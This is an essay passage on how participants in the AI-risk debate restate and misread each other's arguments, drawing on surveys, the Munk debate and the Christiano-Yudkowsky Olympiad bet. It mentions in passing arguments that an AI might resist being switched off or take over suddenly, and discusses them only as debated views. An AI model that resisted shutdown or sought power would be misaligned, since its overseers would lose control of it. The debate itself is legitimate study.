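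Carlsmith's argument had the clearest structure of any in this section. Soares called it "remarkably well-reasoned and thorough", even though he thought its estimate of the risk was much too low. But Soares already thought in terms of agents, goals and power. A researcher who trains image classifiers may first want to know why anyone would describe a neural network that way, and numbering the premises doesn't help with that.

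The study was a small pilot. The popular texts tended to be more technical, less philosophical and written by people in the field, and any of these features could explain the ratings. The ratings are also weak evidence of persuasion. Participants in Field's later experiment found one passage more convincing than the others, but their views didn't change significantly.

Gates also published some of the interview transcripts, in which researchers react to the arguments for AI risk as they hear them. Someone writing an essay like Bengio's could take the headings from those pages and quote people who hold the objections.

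## Restating the other side's case

Bengio wrote both the objections and the replies in his essay, so nobody who held the objections had a chance to correct his wording. Many people in the AI debate don't restate opposing views at all. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) criticizes the debate's factions for mostly promoting their own views without acknowledging others.

A writer who wants to describe an opponent's view can follow Rapoport's rules, build a steelman or try to pass an ideological Turing test. These standards differ mainly in who decides whether the description is good enough. The opponent decides under Rapoport's rules, the writer decides in steelmanning, and an audience that shares the opponent's view decides in an ideological Turing test.

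### Rapoport's rules

The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized a set of rules for criticizing an opponent's argument, which he credits to the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport. According to The Marginalian (2014), Dennett considers them the best antidote to the tendency to caricature opponents. The first rule is to restate the opponent's position so well that the opponent says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic should then list any points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mention anything they learned from the opponent. The last rule, quoted in *Use Rapoport's Rules for Better Conversations and Disagreements*, forbids "so much as a word of rebuttal or criticism" until the critic has done all this.

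Scott Alexander's team followed part of this advice when it called Narayanan and Kapoor 75% allies and named the policies both groups want. But its savanna argument would have failed the first rule, because Narayanan and Kapoor didn't recognize the view the team criticized as their own. They would probably have said so if they had seen a draft.

If an opponent thanks a critic for restating their view, that is good evidence that the critic is addressing what the opponent actually believes. It is weaker evidence that the restatement is complete, because people may also thank a critic for a flattering version that leaves out their weakest claims. Some opponents will never thank a hostile critic, however accurate the restatement. Dennett says of such thanks in *Follow Rapoport's Rules*, "You can't always get that but you can try." When thousands of people hold a view, no one person can approve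 a restatement for all of them.

Following the rule also takes time. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the guide to reasoning transparency, writes in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading* (2016) that critics almost never follow it and that doing so may often not be worth the effort. He values the rule as an outsider to many debates, because a fair restatement saves him a lot of time when he has to form a quick impression. Much of the benefit of the critic's work therefore goes to readers who haven't taken a side.

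### Steelmanning

A straw man is a weak version of an opponent's argument that is easy to refute. A writer who steelmans instead repairs the argument's mistakes, adds better evidence if there is any, and responds to the strongest version they can build.

Strengthening the other side's argument helps in deciding what to believe, because a conclusion can be true even if its defenders argue badly. It helps less in understanding those defenders, who may not hold the improved view. For example, someone might think the case for slow change would be strongest if AI's abilities were about to stop improving, and rewrite Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that way. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that version, because their argument doesn't depend on AI's abilities ceasing to improve.

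Whether a change improves an argument also depends on the writer's worldview. A member of the *AI 2027* team might try to strengthen the normal-technology view by adding a dated scenario for 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to such scenarios, would think this made it worse. A steelman therefore gives the best case the writer can imagine for a conclusion, and the writer would have to ask the other side to learn whether anyone believes the conclusion for those reasons.

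### The ideological Turing test

In the original Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine without seeing either, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. The economist Bryan Caplan adapted the idea to politics in a 2011 blog post on Econlib. He was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals.

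Caplan proposed a test in which he would join a chat room with five liberals who had social science PhDs. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one was not a liberal. Krugman would do the same with five libertarians and an audience of libertarian readers. Whoever fooled more voters would win, and Caplan offered to bet on himself. He added that a fair test should compare similar people in the same field, since an economist's failure to explain a philosopher's views proves little.

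If voters could not tell the pretender from the five real liberals, the pretender would get about a sixth of the votes and so fool about 83% of voters. Someone who fooled more than that would seem more typical than the real liberals, perhaps by repeating familiar phrases that real liberals don't bother with. The score also depends on who the five others are, because one odd liberal could draw most of the votes.

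Caplan called the ability to pass "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom", but passing also takes some acting. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, wrote liberal arguments on his own blog, and most of the readers who responded thought he had failed. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he points out that the readers already knew he was a libertarian, so it wasn't a true test. He also thinks they marked him down for leaving out aggressive rhetoric. One of Caplan's readers objected on Econlib that the test was supposed to measure understanding, not a convincing show of belief, but voters would probably find it hard to judge one without the other.

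Later versions often replaced the chat room with short texts. Readers of Experimental History objected to a written test on US politics because anyone can fake a political allegiance for 100 words, and one said that real understanding would only show under questioning. Another contest, about social justice, asked people to write one essay for their own side and one for the other, and readers judged whether each was sincere. A commenter on Alas, Blog's *Intellectual Turing Test Results* noticed that supporters of social justice had mostly passed as opponents, while opponents had mostly failed to pass as supporters. Scores like these need to be compared with the scores of sincere essays, because if readers accept only 60% of sincere essays, a fake that convinces 55% of readers does almost as well.

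A comment under Caplan's post suggests that a lopsided result could also arise because people with minority views learn the majority's arguments just by living among the majority. In Field's survey, safety researchers knew the harder machine learning terms almost as well as other participants did, while most participants didn't know what instrumental convergence was. Safety researchers might likewise win a contest against other machine learning researchers because they had met the other side's ideas more often, regardless of who was right.

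Nobody seems to have published the results of an ideological Turing test on AI risk. One would be fairly easy to run, but participants might pass or fail because of their vocabulary. A skeptic who understood why a system might resist being switched off, but didn't know the jargon for it, could fail if safety researchers were the judges.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced large language models. They asked people whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, and then what share of the field they thought would agree. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so it is weak evidence of opinion today.

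The respondents' largest error in the survey was about scaling, meaning the use of more data and computing power. They predicted on average that 47% of their colleagues would agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They underestimated agreement with three statements about the main alternatives by 12 to 19 percentage points. Half thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, 51% said the same about built-in assumptions designed by experts, and 61% expected ideas from linguistics or cognitive science to inspire at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030.

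Some of the error about scaling could come from how the survey recorded predictions. Respondents chose one of five ranges, such as 0–20%, and the researchers counted each choice as the middle of its range. People who aren't sure tend to pick a middle range, which pushes the average toward 50%. But this can't explain why respondents guessed well below 50% for statements that half of them supported. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of recent large models didn't reflect what most of the field thought.

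Respondents predicted opinion on other famous controversies much more accurately. They predicted that 49% would say a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 51% did. They were also about right that the field was divided over AGI. 58% said AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% said recent work was a significant step toward it. Respondents who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate. The 5% who felt completely confident had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, although most of the differences between confidence levels were too small to be statistically significant.

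The 327 respondents made up about 5% of the field's active authors. Americans were overrepresented and 37% had found the survey through Twitter, so some of the error may come from differences between the sample and the field. But the actual figures come from the same sample, so respondents also misjudged people much like themselves.

Researchers can waste a lot of effort when they misjudge what their colleagues believe. Michael and colleagues mention some who carefully defend a position they think is provocative when most of the field already holds it. A critic of scaling could easily have done this in 2022. But their survey asked only how many people held each opinion, and someone can know that figure without knowing why people hold the opinion.

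### How skeptics and worried experts summarized each other

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether people know each other's reasons. It describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration in 2023 between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. In a survey at the end, participants named what they thought were each side's three best arguments. The researchers grouped the answers and found that each side's summary of the other mostly matched what the other side had written about itself.

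The skeptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that survival would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. A reader pointed out the omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online overview of the study, and the full report confirms it.

| The concerned group's arguments | The skeptics' summary of them |
|---|---|
| Survival requires many things to go right | Missing |
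| Base rates are hard to use for such a new technology | Included |
| Progress is fast | Included |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Included, but only as something that may be likely |
| Alignment is hard and nobody knows how to solve it | Included, as a technically difficult problem |
| Short-term incentives may make developers careless | Included |
| Not listed | Powerful technology that people understand poorly is inherently risky |
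| Not listed | Extreme dangers call for great caution even if they are unlikely |

The gap may be smaller than it looks. For the argument the skeptics didn't name, the report quotes only one answer, from a participant it calls Yael. Yael said that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that it seems to require several things to happen together. If only one of the 11 concerned participants gave this argument, the skeptics could easily have missed it. The skeptics were also naming the arguments they thought best, so some may have known this one and considered it weak.

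The skeptics' first point was that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time. Nate Soares had made the opposite argument to Carlsmith, that survival would require a list of conditions all to hold. Both sides agree that long lists of requirements are rarely met, but they disagree about whether extinction or survival has the long list. Losing the concerned group's version of the argument still matters, because without it the group's case looks like a chain of speculative steps, each of which the group has to prove.

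The argument for caution, however, was much more popular with the skeptics than with the people they were describing. Most of the skeptics believed the chance of catastrophe was tiny, and this argument works even then, so it may have been the best reason for concern they could accept. They seem to have steelmanned the other side's case somewhat, making it stronger by their own standards.

The concerned group's summary had gaps too, which the reader didn't mention. It had no separate entry for two of the skeptics' six arguments: that there is too little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 is too soon for AI to be that dangerous. A few individual answers touched on both.

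Some participants did more than list arguments. Blake, a skeptic, wrote part of his summary as a member of the concerned group might have, and complained about his own side's "smug dismissiveness". It is unknown whether the concerned group would have thanked him for it, because nobody asked participants during the project if the other group had understood them. Most were satisfied with the other group (seven of the skeptics and six of the concerned), but some commented that it had misunderstood them. The lists also pool the answers of 11 people, so they could be good summaries even if no single member could have written them alone.

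### Restatements by a third party

Someone outside the dispute can also restate a side's case. In *Lab vs. Life*, on the blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman looks for the assumptions behind the slow timeline in *AI as Normal Technology*. He presents the essay's argument in steps, from the weakness of benchmarks as evidence to the need for human supervision. He had already looked for the assumptions behind the timeline in *AI 2027*.

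After several of the steps, Newman adds what people who expect fast progress would probably say. For instance, they might respond to the claim that adoption will be slow by saying that earlier technologies forced companies to reorganize work around them, while a flexible enough AI could adapt itself to the job. They might respond to the claim that AI won't far surpass human ability by saying that it doesn't have to, because a company could make a million copies of its best engineer. These replies let a reader see where the two sides disagree without having to work it out from two very long texts.

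Newman showed a draft to Narayanan and Kapoor, who pointed out several errors. That is close to Rapoport's first rule, and it gives readers a reason to trust his summary that they don't have with Bengio's list of objections. Newman also separates prediction from recommendation, which Narayanan and Kapoor's own later restatement doesn't do. He reduces their essay to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to keep humans in charge.

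But even Newman's careful summary departs from Narayanan and Kapoor's view in its conclusion, where he recommends watching whether AI's capabilities are taking off or developing at a normal pace. According to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis does not depend on this. People on the other side are the ones who recommend watching capabilities first. Newman presents the conclusion as his own reading and takes responsibility for any remaining mistakes, so he isn't attributing it to them, but a reader who stopped there would come away with the wrong test of their view.

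### One author writing both sides

In December 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wanted to work out whether AI companies could reach AGI mainly by scaling up language models. He wrote *Will scaling work?* as a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic.

Skeptic begins with a rough calculation that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more high-quality text than seems to exist. Skeptic adds that having models generate their own training data worked for the board game Go, where a program can check whether it won, but that original reasoning has no such check. Believer replies that such a simple method has already come astonishingly far, and that a model only needs to be better at judging answers than at producing them. Believer then points to benchmark scores that have risen steadily as models grew. Skeptic answers that many of the questions test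 memory, such as one asking who was president when Bill Clinton was born, and that GPT-4 solved only 1.7% of the problems on SWE-bench, a harder test of programming.

The format improves on a list of objections because each character can answer the other's reply. It also forces an author to find something to say for both sides at every turn. Patel then drops the characters and estimates a 70% chance that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, leads to AGI by 2040 and a 30% chance that Skeptic is right. Knowing his view, readers can check whether he favored the side he agrees with. In the main text, Believer has the last word on two of the three questions.

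Patel asked readers to tell him what he had missed, and thanked nine people for comments. He doesn't say whether any of them held Skeptic's view. Because Patel invented Skeptic, the character couldn't object to being misunderstood or insist on discussing something else.

A real opponent can stress a point that the writer treated as minor. Patel later interviewed François Chollet, who created a set of visual puzzles called ARC to test whether AI can solve unfamiliar problems. *Will scaling work?* mentions ARC only in passing, as one of two tests on which the models of the time did badly. According to *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast*, Chollet made it central. He said that existing methods had reached a plateau and doubted that scaling up language models alone would solve ARC, but he considered this a question for experiment, which gave both sides a result to watch for.

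### Understanding without agreement

Caplan thought ideological Turing tests could also help people decide who is right. He argued that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it accurately and still reject it. This test can only favor one side if that side understands the other and is not understood in return. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups summarized each other's views fairly well and kept their own, so Caplan's rule would count equally against the claim that AI is very dangerous and the claim that it isn't.

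Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups probably didn't disagree mainly because they failed to understand the arguments, though they allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer. After eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was still more than a hundred times the skeptics'.

Restating a premise perfectly doesn't give a person any reason to accept it. The skeptics knew that the concerned group relied on instrumental convergence, but many of them still gave little weight to theoretical arguments without real examples. Bill could likewise explain to Ann's complete satisfaction why the bar exam result changed her estimate so much, and still barely change his own.

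## Debates, written dialogues and moderated conversations

Chollet and Patel were talking to each other, so Chollet could tell Patel which point mattered most to him. Alexander exchanged long essays with Narayanan and Kapoor, so a misreading went uncorrected until the other side had written a reply. People who disagree about AI have also tried staged debates, long written dialogues and moderated conversations.

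| Format | Who chooses the question | How soon someone can catch a misunderstanding | Whom the speakers address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged debate | The organizer, in advance | Within seconds, but a correction uses up speaking time | An audience that votes |
| Written dialogue | The participants, who can change it as they go | In the next message or post | Each other, in front of readers |
| Moderated, edited conversation | The moderator and the speakers | During the conversation, or in editing | Each other, then readers of the edited text |

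### The Munk debate

In the 2023 Munk Debate, Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, faced LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. The resolution was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed the speakers beforehand for The Hub, a Canadian news site. He told Mitchell that the organizers had deliberately set a high bar by asking about an existential risk.

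Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) describes the debate's format. Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement, followed by a brief rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it. The voting system apparently broke down at the end, and the organizers asked people to vote by email. They first reported a result of 61% to 39%, then corrected it to 64% to 36%. The side that gains votes wins, so Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a victory for LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the resolution, although nearly two thirds of the voters still supported it.

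The Munk Debate vote is weak evidence that the debate persuaded anyone. The number of people who replied to the email is unknown, and a change in who voted could easily produce a three-point swing. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing doesn't show how many people switched sides. The totals would have been the same if 13% of the audience had moved to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 10% had moved the other way. Before the debate, 92% had said they were prepared to change their minds.

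### Five ways the debaters talked past each other

An AI safety researcher who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark listed five ways the two sides had talked past each other. The first, which he considered minor, was that LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that engineers would solve it. Similarly, a visitor to a city can say that fires rarely spread there, while the fire chief thinks about spreading fires all the time. Bengio noticed the difficulty on stage and, according to *Munk Debate on AI*, told LeCun that proposing solutions meant admitting there was a problem to fix.

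The speakers also drifted into arguing about dates and large language models, though the resolution mentioned neither. The researcher points out that if astronomers found a giant meteor that would hit the earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He was most critical of his own side on this point, because he thought Bengio had come close to conceding that the danger depended on superhuman AI arriving within 20 years. But before the debate, Bengio had told Griffiths that he didn't know when such AI would arrive and that people should start preparing "whether it's three years or 30 years".

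The third problem was tone. Both sides made real arguments, but in ways that also implied sensible people agreed with them. Mitchell, for instance, called her opponents' concerns ungrounded speculation. The researcher thinks arguing this way helps to win a debate but is a bad way to find out what is true.

Fourth, all four speakers and the moderator kept switching between the questions of whether the risk exists and what governments should do about it. A person can think AI might cause human extinction and still oppose a particular ban, as the researcher did at the time.

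Finally, Mitchell argued in her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as misinformation and bias, a claim that experiments have since tested. The researcher objected that every problem distracts from every other problem. He also said that her argument assumed the resolution was false. If AI had a greater than 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, it would deserve attention even if that took attention from other serious problems, and if the chance was practically zero, nobody would need to think about it. But many people's estimates fall between these two levels, and for them it matters how much attention one problem takes from another.

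Some of the confusion came from the resolution. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as arguing only that the risk is "not zero percent" and LeCun as calling it "negligible". A risk of one in a million would fit both descriptions. The post suggests debating whether to slow down AI research, or whether researchers should release their most advanced models for anyone to use. Either resolution would have made it clear to the speakers that they were arguing about policy.

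Mitchell had debated the AI researcher Stuart Russell on an earlier Munk podcast, where the motion called "the quest for true AI" a great existential risk. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* reports that they spent much of the debate on what "intelligence" means. Mitchell argued that a machine that misunderstood incomplete instructions would not be truly intelligent. Her definition excluded such machines from the motion, though they are one of the main dangers that people on Russell's side worry about.

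### What LeCun and Mitchell said for themselves

The researcher also guessed which beliefs lay behind LeCun's and Mitchell's positions. He thought LeCun's optimism came mostly from LeCun's belief that he knew, in outline, how to build a human-level AI that would obey people. The researcher expected LeCun's design to produce an AI with its own goals. If LeCun came to agree, he would also have to give up the argument that good AI systems will defeat bad ones, since nobody would know how to build a good one.

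LeCun's interview with Griffiths partly supports this guess. LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and said he had found a potential solution but hadn't built it, so nobody knew whether it worked. A moment later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

But the researcher's guess leaves out LeCun's second argument, that people just won't build AI if it can't be made safe. He pointed out that engineers in the 1950s seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets and gave them up as too dangerous. LeCun could therefore accept that his design was flawed and still not expect a catastrophe. The disagreement would then be about whether companies would really stop. Tegmark told Griffiths that commercial pressure had already "thrown all our wisdom out the window", since companies had connected AI to the internet and taught it to write code.

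For Mitchell, the researcher named four claims he would try to convince her of:

- Nobody should be 99% sure that a particular advance in AI is more than 30 years away.
- Thirty years from now is still part of the foreseeable future.
- A system can know what people consider right and wrong without caring about it.
- Something can be an existential risk even if nobody has a tested mathematical model of it. If a fleet of alien ships were approaching the earth, people would not wait for such a model before worrying.

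Mitchell's interview suggests that the first two claims would matter to her. She told Griffiths that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, but didn't expect it to replace people in everything they do "in any near future". She also said that current systems have no desires and that people tend to see thoughts and goals in anything that uses language. Her example was a news report that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots off websites. When she looked into it, she found that a person had suggested hiring the worker and typed everything in.

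Mitchell also argued that complex societies, though fragile, are resilient because institutions and technologies form layers that protect people from a sudden shock. She thought AI could amplify disinformation and bias, and perhaps disrupt economies, without threatening humanity's existence. None of the researcher's four claims addresses this argument, so she could accept them all and still vote against the resolution. To change her mind, he would also have to explain how an AI could overcome all those protections.

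Griffiths recorded these interviews before the debate, so they can't show whether LeCun or Mitchell would accept the researcher's account of it. But the interviews show that both had reasons that a sympathetic listener on the other side could miss even after listening to them for an evening.

Von Wendt, who also sided with Bengio and Tegmark, made a simpler mistake. In a table of the speakers' positions, he reported that Bengio put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. The live debate hadn't settled what this figure referred to. A commenter who was evidently Bengio corrected him afterward, writing that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

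Von Wendt drew mostly tactical lessons from the result. He suspected that Mitchell's complete dismissal of the risk had made LeCun look moderate, and suggested pairing Bengio with someone more extreme next time, such as Yudkowsky. That might win votes, but it would not help the two sides understand each other.

### A survey at a book talk

The published totals from the Munk vote also can't show which listeners changed their minds, because they don't link each person's first vote to their second. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched individual answers from before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026.

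The event was a talk and an interview rather than a debate. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

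Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was. Most people chose the same range both times.

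The results varied with how much people said they had already heard or read about the arguments.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Higher estimate | Same | Lower | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
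| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

This is roughly what one would expect if the newcomers had lacked some steps of the argument and Soares supplied them, but also if people who know little about a subject tend to move toward any confident speaker. Comparing the event with a similar talk by a skeptic such as Mitchell could help separate these explanations, but the study had no comparison group. The pattern among experts comes from only two people.

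Newcomers also became more confident, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign of greater clarity. But the newcomers had spent an hour with one advocate and no opponent, and people can easily feel sure of an argument when they haven't heard the best reply to it. Kestin's questions partly made up for the missing opponent, but like the doubter in Bengio's dialogue, he was raising objections on other people's behalf.

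Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Even before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and say that social pressure may have led some people to give higher answers, although the survey was anonymous. They report no later survey to show whether the change lasted, and in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues most of the effect of a persuasive conversation eventually disappeared. The study therefore supports only the claim that one event moved some of an interested audience toward the speaker's view by the end of the evening. It did not test whether anyone understood either side better.

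### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, spent several weeks arguing on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They had no moderator and no time limit. At the start, Hanson wrote a post listing what they agreed on, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact. He said they disagreed most about whether a single AI system could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

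Hanson had studied how economic growth sped up with farming and again with industry, and he thought another such transition could make the world economy double in weeks or months rather than years. But he expected many companies and countries to share in that growth, because innovators trade with one another and copy one another's ideas. Yudkowsky thought that recursive self-improvement could let one project get far ahead of everyone else.

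In one of their exchanges, Hanson asked readers to imagine a company whose tools all helped to improve one another, and which claimed that it would soon dominate the economy. He then revealed that Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had proposed something similar in the 1960s. Engelbart's group did important work but never outpaced the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that an AI redesigning its own thinking would be improving its ability to design, and that Engelbart's project lacked this crucial feature. Better computer tools helped Engelbart's engineers only a little in designing the next tools, he said, and their brains stayed the same.

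Writing gave Hanson time to find a historical case and Yudkowsky time to explain exactly why he thought it didn't apply, which neither could have done as well in a six-minute speech. This narrowed the disagreement, because they now had to ask how strong the feedback would be when the designer was redesigning itself.

They never settled that question. In a December post called "What Core Argument?", Hanson estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required about 60 doublings of an AI's ability in roughly a week, or one every 2.8 hours. He said economies also contain many things that speed each other up, yet usually grow at a steady rate because other factors slow them down. He saw no reason to think self-improvement would be strong enough to overcome such factors. Yudkowsky thought the economic record couldn't answer the question, because human brains had stayed much the same throughout it. He cited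 the evolution of human intelligence as a precedent, but Hanson didn't see why anyone should accept that comparison.

They also disagreed about method. Hanson trusted concepts that researchers had already tested on familiar cases, and he distrusted new theories made up for a single unprecedented event. Yudkowsky thought such an event might leave people with only new theories to use.

Hanson and Yudkowsky misunderstood each other even with unlimited space to write. Several weeks in, Hanson published a summary of their two visions of the future. Yudkowsky responded with "What I Think, If Not Why", which listed his positions without his arguments. He said he disliked stating conclusions without reasons, but felt they couldn't discuss his reasons until Hanson knew what he was claiming. A list like this might have been more useful at the beginning.

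The disagreement came up again in 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games. Yudkowsky took it as evidence that a fairly simple design can become very capable on its own. Hanson replied that success at a single game with clear rules is weak evidence of how many separate advances a general intelligence would need.

### The 2021 conversations and the Olympiad bet

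In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosted a series of written conversations between Yudkowsky and other people who worry about AI. They typed in a chat room, so they could answer each other's questions within minutes, and MIRI published the transcripts. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, was one of the main participants.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both considered AI very dangerous, but they disagreed about how suddenly it would become powerful. Christiano argued that slightly weaker systems would come before any overwhelmingly powerful one and would already be changing the economy. He had predicted that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be hard to miss. Yudkowsky expected regulations and institutions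 to keep most of AI's effects out of the economic statistics until a system was powerful enough to act without anyone's permission. On this point he was closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than to Christiano.

The disagreement was hard to test because, on Yudkowsky's view, the decisive evidence might come too late for anyone to use. Christiano wanted a prediction for the next few years. He thought two people with such different views should disagree in their predictions about almost everything, and he offered to give his odds on almost any question. Yudkowsky said his view implied little about the years before the jump he expected, and that he couldn't tell in advance where Christiano's forecasts would differ from his own. They went through several possibilities before finding one where their odds clearly differed.

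It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition for high school students. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Christiano published the terms in February 2022:

- The event was that an AI built before the competition could win a gold medal in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the time limits of a proposed contest for AI systems called the IMO Grand Challenge.
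- Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%.
- Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem. This meant problem 6, or problem 3 for certain combinations of topics.

The Grand Challenge also required the AI's developers to release its code before the competition. Yudkowsky had rejected that condition because he was predicting what AI would be able to do, not what companies would choose to publish.

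In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental system had scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold, on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Both systems worked within the time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The competition's own graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Yudkowsky therefore won the main prediction, but Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem held up, since neither system solved problem 6.

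The precise wording mattered in 2024, when a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6, which only five of the human contestants solved. But the system needed up to three days for some problems, and because of that year's topics, Christiano's rule counted problem 3, which the system failed to solve, as the hardest.

Christiano had said in advance that Yudkowsky should get one bit of credit for winning. One bit means doubling the odds, and Yudkowsky's 16% for an AI winning gold was twice Christiano's 8%. Someone who had trusted both men's judgment equally would now favor Yudkowsky's by two to one, or 67% to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the same person would have favored Christiano's by only 52% to 48%, because Christiano gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Yudkowsky had stated 16% only as a minimum, so his real estimate may have been higher, but he never said that a gold medal was likely.

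Christiano had also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. But he warned that they would learn little from the result about their deeper disagreement. His argument for gradual progress was about crowded fields where companies had already invested heavily, and few people had been working on automated mathematics, so there was no trend to extrapolate. He thought other questions would have been better tests, but the two of them hadn't managed to find one on which they disagreed.

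How AI reached gold doesn't clearly favor either side. The 2024 system finished one point short, so a person who expects gradual progress can point to a near miss followed by a narrow success. A person who expects jumps can reply that the 2025 systems used a very different method. The 2024 system relied on translating the problems into a formal language, while the later ones read and answered them in ordinary language. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* opens with AI's success at the Olympiad and says that it came more than a decade ahead of forecasters' predictions. The early success is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but it doesn't show that one project will get far ahead of all the others.

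The bet still improved on the 2008 argument. Hanson and Yudkowsky could each interpret AlphaGo Zero in their own favor because neither had said beforehand what such a result would mean. Christiano had written down what he would and wouldn't learn from a gold medal, so it was much harder for anyone to exaggerate its significance later.

### Moderated and edited conversations

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to write a rebuttal and offered Alexander a moderated conversation instead. They reasoned that people talking in real time can correct each other at once, and that they can ask "stupid questions" more easily when the conversation is private and will be edited before publication. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they had taken part in eight to ten such conversations in a year and found them successful.

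A basic question is often the quickest way to find a misreading. Alexander could have asked whether "human ability" included the use of tools, and a one-word answer would have saved both sides several pages of argument about the savanna. But a speaker who asks an opponent what they mean on stage may look unprepared, and someone writing an essay has to guess the answer.

Some of these exchanges are public. In 2025 Asterisk published a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had also taken part in MIRI's 2021 conversations, about what might limit the speed of AI progress. Kokotajlo made his concession about the social effects he had predicted in 2021 during a podcast discussion with one of the two normal-technology authors, and it would have been harder to make in front of a voting audience.

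Griffiths's interviews before the Munk Debate can be roughly compared with the debate itself, because they had the same speakers, moderator and resolution. He asked the speakers which of their opponents' arguments they found most credible. Mitchell chose the misuse of AI by people who want to do harm, which she called "the only plausible one", though she doubted that it could destroy humanity. Tegmark said he was encouraged that more researchers and company heads were taking the danger seriously, but he named no argument from the other side.

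LeCun said that language models like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe", and that they would still be unsafe if somebody scaled them up to human-level intelligence. He didn't think that would happen, because such models lack essential components, and he bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. On this account, LeCun and Bengio agree that building human-level AI by scaling up language models would be dangerous. They disagree about whether anyone could do it and whether the systems LeCun expected to replace them would be safe, which is a much smaller disagreement than the resolution suggested.

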